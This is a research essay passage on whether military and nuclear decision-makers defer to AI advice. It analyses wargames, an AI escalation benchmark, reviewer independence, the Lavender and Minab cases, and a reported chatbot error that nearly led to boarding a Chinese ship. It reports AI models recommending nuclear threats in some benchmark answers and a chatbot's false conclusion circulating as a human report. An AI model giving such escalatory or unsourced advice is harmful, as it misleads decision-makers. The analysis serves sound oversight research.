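### What nuclear wargames have tested

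The next step is to have experienced officials play through a nuclear crisis with and without AI advice, but there is little evidence of this kind. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, writes that much of what people think they know about AI and nuclear risk "rests on theory and historical analogy". He recommends experimental wargames, in which the crisis is simple enough for researchers to run it dozens or hundreds of times while changing one feature, such as whether the players have AI advice. According to the European Leadership Network's profile *Peter Rautenbach*, he is using this method in his doctoral research.

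Other recent games put AI in a different role. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO defence attachés played through about 24 hours of an Arctic crisis against an AI-powered opponent, and the organisers assessed whether it behaved like Russia. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 whose players had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers varied how much players knew about a rival power's use of AI. None of these games was designed to measure whether players would accept wrong advice from their own side's software.

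An older exercise did include advice, and its result counts against Tao's. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports a tabletop exercise about AI in nuclear command, in which players discounted information from AI decision-support tools and trusted human sources more. This was a discussion exercise rather than a controlled experiment. Wehsener and colleagues recommend further study of the size of this gap, and they suspect that distrust may fade as officials get used to AI. If they are right, a finding from early 2023, when few officials had much experience with language models, may already be out of date.

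Much more research has examined what AI models themselves choose in a nuclear crisis. The largest recent example is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. The models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, according to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026).

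No human took part, so these figures do not measure deference. They are not error rates either, because the scenarios have no correct answers. Estimating the danger of a model's advice also requires knowing how often leaders follow it when it is wrong. Suppose a model wrongly recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of crises. If leaders accept one in ten of those recommendations, they will make a mistaken threat in 2 per cent of crises. If they accept half, they will do so in 10 per cent. The benchmark helps estimate how often a model gives wrong advice, but not how often leaders would accept it. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a commentary from May 2026, asserts that models in advisory roles can shape which responses leaders consider acceptable. That may well be true, but testing it would require human subjects.

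One of the benchmark's results bears on how far to trust the advice. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An aide who asked once would see one answer and a short rationale, with no sign that asking again might produce a different answer.

### Why leaders might defer less

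People might defer less to AI in nuclear decisions, because they often accept advice to save effort and would work harder when millions of lives depended on the answer. Extra effort should reduce mistakes that come from laziness, but it would help less when someone is already trying hard and has no better evidence than the machine's. Most of the drone operators who deferred to a robot's random advice said they took the task seriously, and those who were least sure of their answers were the most likely to change them.

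A better reason to expect a smaller effect is that real leaders may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the participants were. Even without AI advice, 3 of Tao's 34 participants launched a nuclear first strike when the indicators were calm. It is hard to believe that one in 11 presidents would do the same, and Tao cites research suggesting that senior decision-makers are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. If a president needed to be 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking first, an AI's estimate of 67 per cent would not be enough, even if the president believed it completely. Real leaders would therefore probably launch on such advice less often than the 22.6 points suggest.

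The drone experiments provide some further support. People who had identified civilians were less easily persuaded to fire than people who had identified enemies were to hold fire. In the statistical models, the odds of reversing an initial judgment about whether to kill were a little over twice as high when the change meant sparing the target. This suggests that people may resist a machine's advice to kill more than its advice to hold back, a question the Israeli targeting experiments left open. In a warning centre, however, an officer may see raising the alarm as the way to save lives.

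Leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons also depends on the information they receive. In an experiment described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), British members of parliament and American and British government employees became more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons when they learned that the public supported it. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found in survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans that opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose. People appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians might support it as a "lesser evil" if the alternative was an attack that would kill millions. Software that ranks a president's options by expected losses would supply these comparisons,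 and could weaken a leader's reluctance even if it gave no false warning and did not recommend a strike.

Seniority could work either way, since it brings experience but also distance from the sensors.

### Why leaders might defer more

Shortage of time is the most familiar reason to expect more deference to AI, but the comparison with the thesis is not straightforward, because its participants had about four seconds for each indicator and a president would have up to ten minutes. The survey also could not reproduce the fear, exhaustion and noise of a real emergency. Tao notes that stress and mental load increase automation bias. A modern system could add to that load. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation imagines Petrov facing dozens of simultaneous high-confidence alerts, each of which he had to acknowledge.

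Years of reliable service would probably matter more. Petrov knew that his system was new, and Tao's participants had used theirs only four times. The Stanley Center expects automation bias to become more widespread as people get used to such systems. But as with Patriot, a long and excellent record can provide very little evidence about the rare warning that matters.

Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 bursts of heat a year and wrongly reports an attack for one in every 10,000. Its operators would see about ten years of correct results for each false alarm, and would have good reason to think it very accurate. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 per year, and that the classifier would never miss one. Over 1,000 years it would produce about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a crisis the chance of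 an attack would be higher, but the operators could not learn from experience how much higher, because nearly all their experience with the classifier would come from days when it correctly reported nothing.

The most important difference may be that leaders can't read the data themselves. In the thesis, participants saw the same 25 indicators the AI used, so a careful reader could notice that the AI's conclusion did not fit them. A real system might combine thousands of signals, and its users might reasonably assume it had found a pattern they had missed. Shanahan warns that AI spread across nuclear command and related systems could give leaders false confidence in their understanding of events.

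These arguments partly concern different decisions. Reluctance and high stakes protect best when the decision is whether to launch, but an officer can accept a machine's warning, call a conference or raise the alert level without feeling that he is starting a war. Twice in June 1980, bomber crews started their engines because of false data, although nobody was close to ordering an attack. Officers are therefore likely to defer to a machine more on these smaller steps than on a launch, and the smaller steps can be dangerous too. Tao warns that a false alarm could lead both sides to keep raising their alert levels in response to each other, but the experiment could not measure this because its participants could only launch or hold back.

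## When does a human review count as independent evidence?

Several people may have agreed with an alarm by the time it reaches a leader. How much their agreement should add to the leader's confidence depends on how often they judged for themselves instead of going along with the machine. The number of the machine's errors they stop depends on this too, as an example with invented numbers can show.

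### A worked example

Suppose a warning system examines 100,000 ambiguous situations, of which 100 are real attacks. It detects 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly reports an attack in 1 per cent of harmless situations. It therefore raises 99 correct alarms, and 999 false alarms for the 99,900 harmless situations. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are real, so after an alarm the chance of an attack is about 9 per cent.

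An analyst now checks each alarm against evidence of her own, and she is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not there is an attack. She confirms about 89 of the 99 real alarms and about 100 of the 999 false ones. When she agrees with the machine, the chance of an attack is 89 in 189, or about 47 per cent. A second analyst, equally accurate and working separately, then checks the alarms she confirmed. He confirms about 80 of the real ones and 10 of the false ones, which raises the chance to about 89 per cent.

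If both analysts repeat the machine's answer, they confirm all 1,098 alarms, and the chance of an attack is still 9 per cent. But a leader who hears that the machine and both analysts agree, and treats them as three independent sources, will believe the chance is 89 per cent, because the leader has counted the same evidence three times. This can happen even if nobody lies and the leader's arithmetic is correct.

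A likelihood ratio measures the weight of an analyst's agreement. It is how many times more likely she is to agree when the attack is real than when it is not. For the independent analyst, the ratio is 90 divided by 10, or 9. Multiplying the odds of an attack by this ratio gives the new odds. After the alarm, the odds are 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10. Her agreement raises them to about 9 to 10, and the second analyst's raises them to about 81 to 10. An analyst who always copies will agree whether or not the attack is real, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

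### When reviewers copy some of the time

Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes. Let *c* be the probability that the analyst copies the machine on a given alarm. If the attack is real, she agrees either because she copies (probability *c*) or because she judges for herself and is right (0.9 times 1 − *c*). If the alarm is false, she agrees either because she copies or because she judges for herself and is wrong (0.1 times 1 − *c*). The likelihood ratio of her agreement is therefore:

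(*c* + 0.9(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*))

She stops a false alarm only when she judges for herself and is right, so the share of false alarms she stops is 0.9(1 − *c*).

| How often she copies | Likelihood ratio of her agreement | Chance of attack after she agrees | False alarms she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9.0 | 47% | 90% |
| 25% of the time | 2.8 | 22% | 67.5% |
| 50% of the time | 1.7 | 15% | 45% |
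| 75% of the time | 1.3 | 11% | 22.5% |
| Always | 1.0 | 9% | 0% |

The last two columns both depend on 1 − *c*, the share of alarms she judges for herself. The denominator is the share of false alarms she lets through, so her approval counts as evidence only to the extent that she would have refused a false alarm. The firebreak view and the laundering view therefore disagree about how large *c* is. The experiments with cadets and drone operators suggest that *c* is low when people can inspect the evidence and much higher when they can't.

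An analyst who sometimes copies the AI can still be well worth having as a filter, even when her agreement is rather weak evidence of an attack. If she copies a quarter of the time, she stops three quarters as many false alarms as a fully independent analyst. But her agreement raises the chance of an attack by only 13 percentage points instead of 38, because she lets through more than three times as many false alarms, and false alarms greatly outnumber real ones. If two analysts each copy half the time, and do so separately, their joint agreement raises the chance to about 23 per cent, but a leader who assumes they are fully independent would put it at 89 per cent.

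In this model, an analyst who copies the software never rejects an alarm, so any rejection must reflect her own judgment. After a rejection, the chance of an attack drops from 9 per cent to about 1 per cent, however often she copies the software on other occasions. A leader who doesn't know how much the staff defer to the software should therefore discount their approvals but give their rejections full weight.

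More independent reviewers also reject more real alarms. The fully independent analyst wrongly rejects about 10 of the 99 real alarms, while one who copies the AI half the time rejects about 5. A government that fears missing an attack more than it fears a false alarm therefore has some reason to want deferential reviewers, although it should give their agreement less weight.

### What makes evidence separate

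An analyst can repeat a machine's mistake without being lazy or even knowing its answer. The calculation holds only if the analyst is no more likely to make a mistake when the machine has made one. Two people who have never spoken will fail that test if they read the same faulty data. That is why officers in November 1979 had to check sources other than their screens.

There is some reason to expect a person with access to the original data to add independent evidence. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) cites research in adversarial machine learning, which searches for inputs that fool AI systems. This research has found AI mistakes that human perception would easily avoid. People and machines are good checks on each other when they make different mistakes.

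Amoroso and colleagues also describe an incentive to copy the AI. An officer who overrides it and is wrong can expect personal blame, while one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the AI. This is the opposite of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the operator takes the blame for the machine. Which applies will depend on the organisation, but an officer who expects blame only for overriding will copy more often.

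### Do people and AI do better together?

If people supplied independent evidence and combined it well with the machine's, the pair should beat either one working alone. In the worked example, the machine alone makes 1,000 mistakes, of which 999 are false alarms and one is a missed attack. If an alarm goes forward only when one fully independent analyst confirms it, mistakes fall by almost nine tenths, to about 111, of which 100 are false alarms and 11 are missed attacks. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm.

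Experiments suggest that people often fail to achieve such gains. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and combinations did significantly better in tasks that involved creating content.

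The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better, but adding a person to a better-performing AI tended to lower accuracy. In one of the experiments, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

A person who always copied the AI would score the same as the AI, so a human-AI pair that scores lower than the AI alone must be rejecting the AI's correct answers more often than its wrong ones. This counts against both the assumption that people simply repeat a machine's conclusions and the assumption that their own judgment, when they use it, improves on the machine's.

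The comparison with missile warning is loose. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023 and mostly used civilian tasks, and an average over many tasks can hide large differences. The analyst in the worked example is less accurate than her machine, and Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in that situation. But she reviews only alarms. If she made the final decision in all 100,000 situations with the same 90 per cent accuracy, she would raise about 10,000 false alarms. A less accurate reviewer can therefore still be useful if the procedure limits what she can overrule.

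### The dispute over Lavender

The most disputed real review is Israeli officers' review of the output of Lavender, software that scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to a militant group. In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported that officers spent about "20 seconds" on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army did not require officers to check why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. Fortune (2024) noted that +972's sources were unnamed and said it could not verify their accounts.

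The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this description. In a statement reproduced in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), they called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and not "a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". According to UPI (2024), a spokesman said that analysts had to carry out an independent analysis, after which an intelligence officer and a field commander had to approve every target. The directives he described set out a strong series of checks, but the officers were describing what they did in practice, so both accounts could be accurate.

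Later reporting contested the 20-second figure. In December 2024 the Washington Post reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or its companion system Gospel, which finds buildings and other physical targets, took between three minutes and five hours. Kahn and colleagues based their doubts about the original timing on this investigation. It is good evidence that 20 seconds was not the general rule, but it does not show that the review was thorough. The Post's sources, many of them also anonymous, said that the army had required two pieces of human-source intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained personnel attacked people without any corroboration. Another source said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male, as +972 had reported.

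The number of human sources matters more here than how long the review takes. According to the Post, a person's score could rise because they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phones or addresses, or appeared in Hamas files. An analyst who spent five hours rereading those records might only be repeating the software's reasoning. A report from an informant who knew the person could be independent evidence even if it took one minute to read.

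Checking that the target is male improves accuracy very little. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people as militants and, at the reported error rate of one in ten, 100 of them are not. If all 900 militants and 90 of the people marked by mistake are men, the check removes ten mistakes, and the share of correct identifications rises from 90 per cent to just under 91.

The Post describes another check that was less independent than it sounds. Soldiers used facial recognition to match photographs of people in their homes with images in the Lavender database. The matches appeared accurate, but they showed only that the person in the house was the one Lavender had flagged. Some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that these people were still active members of a militant group.

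Senior commanders could also have counted the same evidence twice, because they did not know whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," one former senior official told the Post, adding that even the person who prepared the report might not have known the difference. A commander who received two reports supporting the same target could not have known whether the second added any new evidence.

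Amoroso and colleagues argue that pressure from above made copying more likely. They cite a +972 source who said that members of the targeting division felt judged by the number of targets they produced, and who compared the work to a factory. They conclude that the review breached the legal duty to take precautions before an attack, but that conclusion depends on anonymous accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. None of these accounts gives the most useful figure, the share of mistaken recommendations that reviewers rejected.

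### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults died. Many people suspected AI, because American forces were using Palantir's targeting platform, Maven. Maven had suggested targets for the campaign, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

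The evidence so far points to human error. People briefed on the military's preliminary investigation told the New York Times (2026) that officers created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data provided by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Investigators thought it "unlikely" that new AI tools were the main cause, according to *Probe finds US fault in deadly Iran school strike*, torre.news' summary of the Times' reporting. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and others familiar with the bombing also blamed people. According to Military Times, they explained that people had curated the outdated data that went into Maven.

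The strike is therefore poor evidence about deference to AI, but better evidence about reviews that share a source. American forces normally strike a target only after a nomination, a legal review and a senior commander's approval. The school had once been part of a naval base, but satellite images show a wall separating it from the base since 2015, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The database entry alone would have given a reviewer no reason to question the target, but recent images could have.

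Suppose three reviewers each catch nine errors in ten. If they work from separate evidence, all three will miss only one error in 1,000. If they all rely on the same entry, they may all miss the same one in ten, which is no better than a single reviewer. We can only infer that the reviewers of the Minab target shared a source, because nobody has published what each of them looked at, and in March the Post could not establish who had approved the target.

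A more damaging account appeared in July. Cohen's sources, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform. If this is right, the software correctly flagged the intelligence for another look, and the commanders overruled it. Their approval then gave the old record more authority but added no new evidence. That is the worry behind the laundering view, except that here the original conclusion came from people.

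The number of targets made it harder to check each one again. The school was one of about 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day with Maven's help, according to the Bloomberg report that Keating cites. If checking recent images took half an hour per target, checking them all would take about 500 hours. Palantir has since upgraded Maven to review its intelligence again before it makes a recommendation. This should help if the system brings in newer evidence, but not if it only rechecks the same entry.

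The full explanation may still change. AP (2026) found still no final public accounting more than 120 days after the strike. Cohen reported that by early July the military had not begun its usual review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An American official replied that a separate investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the failures behind the strike went back years.

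Missile warnings depend on live sensors, so a decade-old record is less likely to cause a false warning. But a president's strike options depend partly on records of what each foreign site contains. Several officers could approve an option in good faith without any of them checking whether a building was still a command post.

### Is there time for a separate check?

Independent evidence takes time to collect, and a nuclear warning allows very little. Amoroso and colleagues doubt the common argument that AI would give leaders more time. An officer can't tell from a high accuracy rate in tests whether today's alarm is one of the rare mistakes, so someone still has to verify it. If the verifier also needs to understand why the software raised the alarm, opaque software will slow the check. Checking could take as much time as the software saved, or more. For instance, if the software finishes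 its analysis three minutes sooner but needs four extra minutes of checking, the president has one minute less.

This objection is stronger against the claim that AI gives leaders extra time than against using AI at all. Alarms from older systems needed checking too, so only the additional checking counts against the AI. An officer can also do some of it while the software is still working, for example by telephoning a radar station. But if a government skipped the check to keep the minutes AI had saved, the president would have longer to think about the alarm and no better evidence of whether it was true.

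## Does human handling make a machine's conclusion more credible?

Officers can set aside time to check a machine's conclusion only if they know a machine produced it. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American commanders apparently did not know that a report on a Chinese ship came from a machine, and military aircraft were in the air before anyone found out.

### The Chinese ship

CNN broke the story on 18 September. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote that the report had "immediately set off alarm bells" when it circulated across the American military. Their sources described these steps:

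1. An analyst in Special Operations Command, which oversees the American military's commando units, asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
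4. Commanders treated the report as accurate and planned to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board.
5. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off.

All of this comes from anonymous sources, and some claims have more support than others. In the passages of CNN's article that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces, four people describe the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two said planes were in the air, as did a third person. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted.

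Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Outsiders therefore can't judge how bad the mistake was. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, meaning the chatbot made up its conclusion. But the chatbot could also have misread a genuine document, or mistaken ordinary industrial equipment for weapons parts, as a human analyst might. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the difference is small, because the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

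Officials have neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which was running the war with Iran, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose report The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The closest thing to an official reply comes from a Defense Department official in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026), who says that the military assesses "hundreds of potential threats" on any given day and does not comment on specific intelligence reports. In China, the state newspaper Global Times published academics' reactions. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), Shen Yi of Fudan University says that the speed AI offers becomes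 a risk when it takes precedence over verification.

The decision was about a conventional boarding at sea, not the use of nuclear weapons, and the only nuclear element was the supposed cargo. Unlike a single analyst's report, a missile warning also has to be checked across different kinds of sensor. The case matters here because a clash between two nuclear-armed states could start this way. It also matters because the error spread in the way Shanahan had warned about a year earlier, passing from a general-purpose tool into military planning with nothing to show that AI had been involved.

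### Two readings of the case

The case is almost a model example of the laundering view, because a chatbot's mistake became an analyst's report and commanders acted on it. Schuler writes that the familiar format "apparently" made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, and The Maritime Executive describes the report as "formatted like any other". But the analyst also used AI for the formatting, so much of the disguise came from software. The analyst's own contribution seems to have been accepting the answer and sending it on with the authority of a military intelligence office.

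Keating thinks the episode looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has reported what the analyst did to check the answer. It can't be true of commanders who did not know that AI was involved, because as far as they knew, they were relying on a colleague. Training them to question software would not have helped, since they had no sign that any had been used.

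Nobody has established whether the report's format made the difference. A claim that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts through a war zone would have alarmed commanders whatever its source. They might have sent up aircraft as a precaution even if the report had been labeled at the top as a chatbot's work, just as bomber crews started their engines on ambiguous data in June 1980. It would help to know whether officials discovered the error or the chatbot's role first. If they began to doubt the cargo only after learning that AI had written the report, the missing label had probably helped hide the error. If they found the error first and then traced it to the chatbot, the label would have mattered less. CNN's wording fits both, and Keating notes that the article does not explain exactly how the error came to light.

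Supporters of the firebreak view can point out that an independent check worked in the end. People stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship, and according to Schuler they did it by going back to the underlying intelligence instead of rereading the conclusion. The ship continued its voyage.

How reassuring that is depends on why officials looked again. If procedure requires a review of the intelligence before any boarding, the safeguard worked, though late. If somebody just happened to doubt the intelligence, the next error may not be caught. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, but there is no published count of them or of how many people caught in time. A last-minute check is also much less useful in nuclear warning, because a president might have less than ten minutes in total, while these officials had as long as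 it took to plan a boarding and get aircraft into the air.

### From aversion to lost labels

A more general argument starts from the experiments on algorithm aversion. If soldiers discount a recommendation because software produced it, the same recommendation should persuade them more when it carries a colleague's name instead.

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts, and a chatbot puts the chance at 70 per cent. If he knows the figure came from a chatbot and gives it a weight of one fifth, his estimate rises to 22 per cent. If an analyst passes on the same figure without mentioning the chatbot, and the commander gives it a weight of one half, his estimate rises to 40 per cent. Unless the analyst has checked something, the commander's estimate is 18 points higher only because he thinks the figure is the analyst's.

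The idea that human handling makes a machine's conclusion more credible is an inference, not a finding. Participants in the Israeli experiments knew whether software or human officers had supplied the intelligence. In practice, several people handle a report, and its readers may not be told where it originated. The inference assumes that these readers would then treat the report as a colleague's work. It also assumes that the participants were reacting to the word "AI", and not to something in the content that would still put readers off.

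Algorithm aversion protects an army as long as AI advice is labelled, but it also makes losing the label more harmful. Officers who trusted software and people equally would be no worse off without the label, because they would have believed the chatbot anyway. Evidence of algorithm aversion therefore counts against the idea that soldiers defer to machines, but supports the idea that a human name gives a machine's conclusion extra authority. These two halves of the laundering view fit together most easily if they describe different people, for example when a trusting analyst passes a chatbot's answer to sceptical commanders. The ship report may have been a case of this, though nobody has said how the commanders felt about AI.

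The extra trust can also be deserved. If analysts usually check what they send, a commander is right to give an analyst's figure more weight than a chatbot's. That trust is a mistake only when the analyst hasn't checked the figure and the commander can't tell.

An experiment at West Point is evidence against the idea that human handling makes a machine's conclusion more credible. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers about as often on the advice of a human analyst as on the advice of an algorithm. If that holds elsewhere, presenting an algorithm's advice as a human analyst's would have almost no effect on how often people follow it. Tossell and colleagues gave cadets either robot or human assistants, and those cadets also responded to both in nearly the same way.

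The results may differ from those in Israel because the cadets were only identifying aircraft, while the Israeli personnel were most averse to software when a strike would do heavy collateral damage. If the task does explain the difference, labels matter most when the most lives are at stake, which would be worrying for nuclear decisions. But the studies also differ in country, rank and method, so this is only a guess.

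The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as well tested. An official report format may reassure readers in the same way, because it suggests that the usual checks have taken place. If so, commanders may have believed the ship report because it appeared to have been checked, and paid little attention to whether a person or a machine had written it.

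### Experiments that change only the label

Researchers have tested the effect of labels more directly by giving members of the public the same text and varying only what they are told about its author, with mixed results.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) provides the strongest evidence against a label effect. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Of those who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it. Yet the labels made no significant difference to how much the messages changed people's attitudes, how accurate people thought the messages were, or whether they intended to share them.

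The group that believed a human expert had written the argument closely matches the situation the laundering view describes, since these people were reading a machine's argument under a person's name. The argument was not detectably more persuasive to them than to the others. However, both labels described the source as an expert, and the West Point result suggests that people care about how competent a source is. A human name may therefore have added little to the credibility of an AI that already seemed impressive. It might help more if readers regarded the chatbot as unreliable.

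*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), by contrast, found that British adults thought an article less accurate when a label said that AI had generated it. Half of the sample read the article with the label and half read it without. The label's broader effects were limited. Some earlier experiments had found that AI labels lowered the perceived accuracy or quality of a text, while others had found no significant effect. The researchers suspected that these results differed partly because earlier studies had relied on volunteers, so they used a probability sample, which draws participants at random from the population.

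Their comparison is also the closest to the ship case. The report lacked a statement that AI had produced its conclusion, but as far as anyone has reported, the analyst did not claim to have done the work alone. If such a statement makes readers think a text is less accurate, leaving it out makes them think the text is more accurate than they would if they had been told. It is less clear whether that would change what a commander does, because people can have some doubts about a report and still act on it.

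*Label Over Logic* (2026) is the study most relevant to errors, because some of its texts contained logical fallacies. Participants saw identical content under one of four labels (human, AI, human with AI assistance, and AI with human assistance) or with no label. They gave the best ratings to content they believed a human had written. Content labeled as human with AI assistance may have had a smaller advantage, but the evidence was only suggestive and came from participants who had correctly identified the label.

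In an exploratory analysis, people took the label "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas that AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas that a person had refined. This matters for military reports, where a vague note is easy to add. "Prepared with AI assistance" would have been true of the ship report, but many readers would probably have imagined that an analyst had identified the cargo and used software to tidy the prose, when the software had also supplied the conclusion.

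These experiments make it plausible that a human name adds some credibility, but not that it adds much, and they are weak evidence about commanders. Their participants were reading for a survey and had nothing to lose by being wrong. Commanders know which office a report came from, have probably relied on that office before and may have to act within the hour. They might therefore give a colleague's name far more weight than survey participants give to an anonymous "human expert", or they might concentrate on the evidence and ignore the name because so much depends on being right.

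A direct test would need two stages. Analysts would receive an AI assessment, sometimes a wrong one, and write a report on it. Commanders would then receive those reports with or without a clear statement of what the AI had contributed. If more commanders acted on the wrong assessments when the statement was missing, the difference would measure how much credibility an AI's error gains when its source is not clearly disclosed. The experiments described here do not test this, because each involves one person reacting to one source.

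### Who gets the blame

Human handling can also change who is held responsible for a mistake. This is easy to confuse with added credibility, which affects what people believe before they decide. A duty officer who signs a warning but notes that nobody has checked the software's conclusion takes responsibility for sending it without giving readers more reason to believe it. An anonymous report in an official format may make the conclusion more credible even though nobody takes responsibility for it.

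Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found signs of this difference in three survey experiments with a representative sample of the American public. They varied how much control a human or a machine had over a military system, and asked how much people trusted the system and blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. They separated trust in the system's reliability from interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another. As the machine gained autonomy, interpersonal trust and blame for the operator both fell, but trust in the system's reliability barely changed.

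These results mean that giving a person more control did not make people think the system was much more accurate, but did give them someone to trust and someone to blame. This fits the idea that human handling shifts responsibility better than the idea that it adds credibility. The fit is imperfect, because a president who trusts a general personally may also believe what the general says about an attack. The experiments were also about operating weapons rather than passing on information.

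The war college officers in Lushenko's survey trusted systems with shared control more than fully autonomous ones. Because he asked them for a single rating of trust, their reasons are unclear. Some may have meant that a supervised system makes fewer mistakes, and others that they prefer to have a person in charge.

People can be blamed for a decision they had little influence over. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake when they know the human could in theory have taken control. A rule that puts a human in the loop means that someone could in theory take control of every decision, including those where they have neither the time nor the evidence to do so.

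Blaming the person can then reduce blame for the machine. In the third of three studies in *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whether that party was a human or a machine. This gives some experimental support to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. But people also blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and were no more lenient towards machines. An operator who skipped a required check would deserve some of the blame.

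It is hard to say which norm the analyst in the ship case broke. Schuler cites the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which require personnel to exercise appropriate judgment, but CNN reported that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output. News coverage also leaves it unclear who misidentified the cargo. The one-line summary of The Straits Times article blames the analyst, while the article itself blames the chatbot.

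Responsibility for a conclusion can, however, make listeners more likely to believe it. A president may think that a general would not vouch for a warning without checking it, because a false one would end the general's career. This reasoning is sensible in most of government, where people have time to read what they sign and expect to face the consequences, but it is much less reliable during a missile warning. The general may have had only two minutes and the same screen as everyone else. Fear of a later inquiry is also a weak incentive for someone who believes that the warheads will land before an inquiry can be held.

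## Which measures make human review more effective?

If fear of a later inquiry won't make a general check a missile warning, the check has to come from prior training, the information on people's screens and required procedures. Researchers have tested several such measures, mostly on medical staff, students and volunteers. The results suggest how each measure could fail in a warning centre, but not how large its effect would be there.

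### Training with a system that fails

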